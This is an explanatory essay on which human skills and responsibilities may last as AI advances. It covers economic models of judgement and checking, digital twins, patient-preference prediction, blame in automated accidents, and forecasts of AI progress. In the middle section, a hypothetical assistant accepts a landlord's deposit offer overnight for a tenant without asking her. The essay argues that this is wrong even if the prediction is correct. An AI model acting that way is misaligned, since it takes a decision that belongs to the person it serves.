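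An invented case illustrates their model. A patient has one of two equally likely conditions and can choose whether to have an operation. Not having it is worth 6 to her. In each condition, having it would be worth either 10 or 0, depending on how she weighs its benefits against its after-effects. Until she thinks this through, the two values are equally likely. In this case, prediction means that an AI system tells her which condition she has, and judgement means that she works out what the operation would be worth to her in each.

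| Average value to the patient | Without judgement | With judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Without prediction** | 6 | 7 |
| **With prediction** | 6 | 8 |

Without judgement, she expects the operation to be worth 5 in either condition, so she declines it whatever the diagnosis. With judgement alone, she has the operation only if it would be worth 10 in both conditions, which has a one-in-four chance. With both judgement and the AI's diagnosis, she has it whenever it would be worth 10 in the condition she has. Judgement therefore adds one point without the AI and two points with it.

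The table assumes that judgement takes no time. In the full model it does take time, and a prediction also saves people from thinking about conditions they don't face. The faster they can judge, the less time this saves, so beyond a certain point better judgement makes prediction less valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgement and lowers the returns to others.

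A newer model, from *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), concerns the ability to notice what to improve next. A worker finds another improvement with probability γ in each round and stops when she fails to find one. If each improvement is worth M after costs, the expected total is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose an AI tool raises M from 10 to 15. A worker with γ = 0.5 goes from 10 to 15, while one with γ = 0.9 goes from 90 to 135, so the gap between them grows from 80 to 120. Experiments have often found that gaps narrow instead. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, the weakest participants gained the most from AI, although people gained more from the stronger of the two models. Agrawal and colleagues expect gaps to narrow at first, while AI mainly replaces skill in carrying out work, and to widen later as differences in judgement matter more.

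AI may learn to do the judging as well, and these models can't rule that out because they assume it won't. The 2019 chapter states in a footnote that only humans can do judgement, but its main text acknowledges that people can encode judgement in a machine, for example by specifying what a self-driving car should do in each situation. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle both the common situations and the most obscure ones, leaving those in between to people. In common situations people know the best action, and in the most obscure ones nobody knows anything better than a default.

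The 2025 model assumes that γ is the same with and without the tool. But if an assistant suggested improvements well enough to give both workers a γ of 0.9, both would reach 135, and a talent for noticing opportunities would add nothing.

### Whether checking stays scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to take over much of this judgement and argue that checking will be the lasting bottleneck. For each task, they ask whether an AI agent can do it for less than a person's wage, and whether a person can check the result for less than anyone is willing to pay for safety.

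| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where competition pushes firms to use agents whose work nobody checks. In their model, the cost of checking is w × t / S, where w is the checker's hourly wage, t is how long the truth takes to emerge, and S is the checker's experience. If t is four hours, a novice with S = 1 who is paid $50 an hour costs $200. An expert with S = 4 needs only one hour, which costs $150 at a wage of $150 an hour, but $250 if a shortage of experts raises the wage to $250.

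When work becomes cheaper to carry out, checking it becomes a larger share of the total cost. Suppose a company pays $400 for a market report and $100 to have it checked. Halving the cost of checking would save 10% of the total. If an agent writes the report for $4, the same improvement saves 48%, so the company has much more reason to invest in checking. But checkers won't necessarily be paid more. Their wages will stay low if plenty of people can do the job or if the company needs no more reports than before.

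The claim that human checking will remain the bottleneck is also partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues classify any check that a machine can do, such as running a standard test on a program, as execution. The human category therefore shrinks whenever machines become able to check something new, and it could become very small. They object that an AI system checking another will share its blind spots. This is a serious problem when one language model checks a similar one, but not for the kernel that checked Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

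Catalini and colleagues also discuss a rival model by Restrepo, in which AI eventually does everything essential to economic growth. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate people's work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, though total wages don't drop below their earlier level. Catalini and colleagues reply that unchecked AI agents would waste resources on work that only looks useful. The two models therefore differ on whether AI can do without human checking. Economic theory can't settle that question because the answer depends on future AI systems.

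Defenders of the scarcity argument can still reply that every check needs a standard. A perfect checker can determine whether a report meets the company's requirements, but those requirements depend on what the company wants.

### Who settles what people want

The argument from aims is that a result is good or bad only in relation to what somebody wants, and only the people concerned can decide what that is. Forming and stating the question should therefore remain their job.

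However, an assistant can ask people what they want, infer it from their past behaviour, and perhaps predict it better than they can themselves. For example, someone may sincerely say that she'll spend the evening reading when her viewing history suggests that she'll watch television.

Researchers test this idea with digital twins, language models that receive information about a particular person and answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins, built from interviews and surveys, that predicted people's answers 86% as well as those people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Twins in another project reached about 88% on the same measure.

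These figures overstate how well the twins capture individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, on data from the second project, twins given only demographic information were right 76.5% of the time. When 500 of the person's own answers were added, accuracy was 75.7%. In a larger study, twins' answers correlated with those of the people they represented at only 0.20 on average. The twins apparently got much of what they did right by giving answers that similar people tend to give. Two-hour interviews did improve accuracy over demographics alone, so better information may help, and the remaining errors may not last.

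### An assistant that is never wrong about you

Suppose the tenant's assistant can predict her choices without error. Her landlord offers to return $600 of her $1,000 deposit. The assistant predicts that she will accept, and accepts for her overnight. She reads the offer in the morning and finds that she would have taken it.

She has lost no money, but she still has grounds for complaint because the decision was hers and nobody asked her. Similarly, a neighbour who knows exactly how she will vote has no right to fill in her ballot.

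"She would accept $600" is true or false, and an assistant could be better than the tenant at getting it right. But even perfect prediction wouldn't give the assistant authority over the preference, because authority means being entitled to make the choice count. If she had told the assistant the day before to accept anything over $550, it would have been entitled to accept, even if it predicted her badly and she would have held out for $700 that morning. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction between consulting an adviser and authorising it to act.

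One might reply that nothing of value was lost if the choice would have been the same. Medical ethicists have a similar dispute about patients who can't make decisions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a language model, trained on a patient's own data, that would predict which treatment the patient would choose. On one view, doctors respect a patient's autonomy if they correctly identify what the patient would choose. Critics hold that how doctors reach that conclusion also matters.

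*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, helps explain the disagreement. Autonomy can mean authenticity, where a decision fits the patient's preferences, or sovereignty, where the patient weighs the options and decides. A perfect predictor of preferences would fully achieve authenticity but contribute nothing to sovereignty. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* supports the critics, arguing that a prediction differs in kind from a preference that a patient has formed, reflected on and authorised for later use.

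*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* grants some of the criticisms of the tool but denies that they are reasons against developing it. The argument is persuasive for an unconscious patient who left no instructions, because she can't decide for herself whatever the doctors do, and her relatives would also be guessing. It doesn't apply to the tenant, because her assistant could have waited until breakfast and asked her.

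Predicting what someone would choose is also different from predicting what they would endorse. If the tenant would accept $600 only because she is exhausted, a perfect prediction reproduces her mistake. Telling people what they will do can change what they do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made choices that an AI system had supposedly predicted. One explained choosing "the action that aligns with the AI's prediction", while another wanted the decision to be their own. The first believed that matching the prediction would save money, so the choice was not necessarily blind deference. But a stubborn tenant could falsify any forecast she heard by choosing differently, so an assistant could always predict her correctly only if it didn't tell her its forecasts.

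People therefore keep authority over their aims however good AI becomes, unless they give it away. But this authority is not a skill, and the tenant exercises it as fully when she answers yes or no to a good question from her assistant as when she writes a careful prompt. If assistants get much better at asking questions, the skill of stating a request well could lose most of its value, though the decision would still be hers.

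### Good questions in mathematics

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Ord pointed out that more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would therefore need some way to find the few that matter. This claim is about choosing questions, though it is easy to mistake for the argument from aims. Ord saw very little evidence that AI could find the statements that matter, but added that the ability might arrive very swiftly.

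In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) counters that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He agrees that new concepts matter more to mathematics than long lists of solved conjectures, but argues that AI labs mostly want methods that work, so solving well-defined problems is much more useful in AI research.

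AI could learn to find fruitful questions, but that ability would not determine what mathematicians want from mathematics. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao urges mathematicians to discuss their field's goals and values. If they mainly want to understand something, they may reasonably spend years on a question that an AI system could settle overnight.

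### Someone has to answer for it

The responsibility argument concerns harm to other people. When an agent wrongly evicts a tenant or a tool misses a bleed, someone owes the victim an explanation and perhaps compensation. An AI system has no money of its own, and punishing it would not help the victim, so a person or organisation has to answer for what it does. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to earn large sums by accepting liability for agents' work.

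A person who answers for a system without being able to influence it is only a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that started the trouble.

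In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off in self-driving mode. Investigators' findings suggested that this braking would have stopped the car in time. Days later, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver, who had been looking down.

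The operators in both cases made mistakes, but Elish objects that they received more blame than their control over the system justified. Rules alone can cause this. Aviation authorities treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilots can be at fault under those rules.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard about it, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which can show how blame gets misplaced but not how often this happens.

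An article on AIhub adds that operators quietly correct many errors before they cause harm, and the AI system gets the credit for being reliable. An employer may then conclude that the operator is unnecessary.

These points are compatible with the claim that someone must be held responsible, but they show that responsibility should go to whoever can change the outcome. That is often the company that chose the system, set the workload and could have switched it off. Green's demand that institutions prove human oversight works before they rely on it follows the same logic.

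But if companies carry the responsibility, the argument protects fewer jobs than it seems to. A company can handle compensation for a million automated decisions with an insurance policy and a small complaints department. Only the duty to explain and correct what a system does requires people with the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues describe. Lawmakers could weaken even that duty, for example by setting up a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault.

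### Lists of skills that will last

These arguments underlie several lists of the competences people will need. Of the lists below, the one by Dakan and Feller that Anthropic uses and the one in the European Union's AI Act describe only what people need now.

| Source | Competences | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | Checking AI work and accepting liability for it; settling conflicts between values; acting where nobody has a reliable guide | An economic model |
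| Agrawal and colleagues | Noticing opportunities; knowing which action suits a situation | An economic model meant to explain earlier studies of computers and AI |
| Ord | Asking good questions; opening new fields | The history of mathematics and a lack of evidence that AI can do this |
| Dakan and Feller | 24 behaviours, such as clarifying the goal and checking facts | A description of good practice, partly observed in chats |
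| AI Act | Understanding a system's limits; interpreting, overriding and stopping it | A legal requirement |

Most of the lists include some form of choosing what to do and checking the result. This agreement is weak evidence that the skills will last, because the forecasts all start from what AI does badly or expensively today.

The most relevant data come from the labour market. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists people. This supports the claim that carrying out work is losing value and is consistent with the claim that judgement is keeping its value. But it can't show what will happen when AI gets better at judgement,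 and none of the lists is based on evidence that a skill kept its value as AI improved at it.

### How long the arguments hold

In a November 2026 essay, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel expected AI to then speed up its own development enough to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. The essay's evidence includes rapid progress in mathematics and an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI.

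Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves for a long time with a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Agents produced flawed research papers and training methods in the tests described earlier, which supports such caution, though newer models have since appeared. Ord was also sceptical. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, but this was before the mathematical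 results that helped change Patel's mind.

The scarcity argument depends entirely on AI's limits, because it fails for any skill that AI can supply cheaply. The part of the argument from aims about finding and stating good questions also depends entirely on those limits. The tenant's authority over her own choices doesn't depend on them, and neither does the need for someone to answer for harm. But as AI improves, people will be less able to exercise that responsibility by checking individual decisions. They will exercise it more by choosing systems, limiting their powers and paying for the damage their mistakes cause.

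A student who is 20 now will be 24 in 2030 and 34 in 2040. If Patel is right, the skills that the scarcity argument favours could lose their market value around the time she finishes training. If Erdil's median is right, she could earn a living from them for about a decade. In either case, an assistant would still need her permission to settle a dispute in her name.
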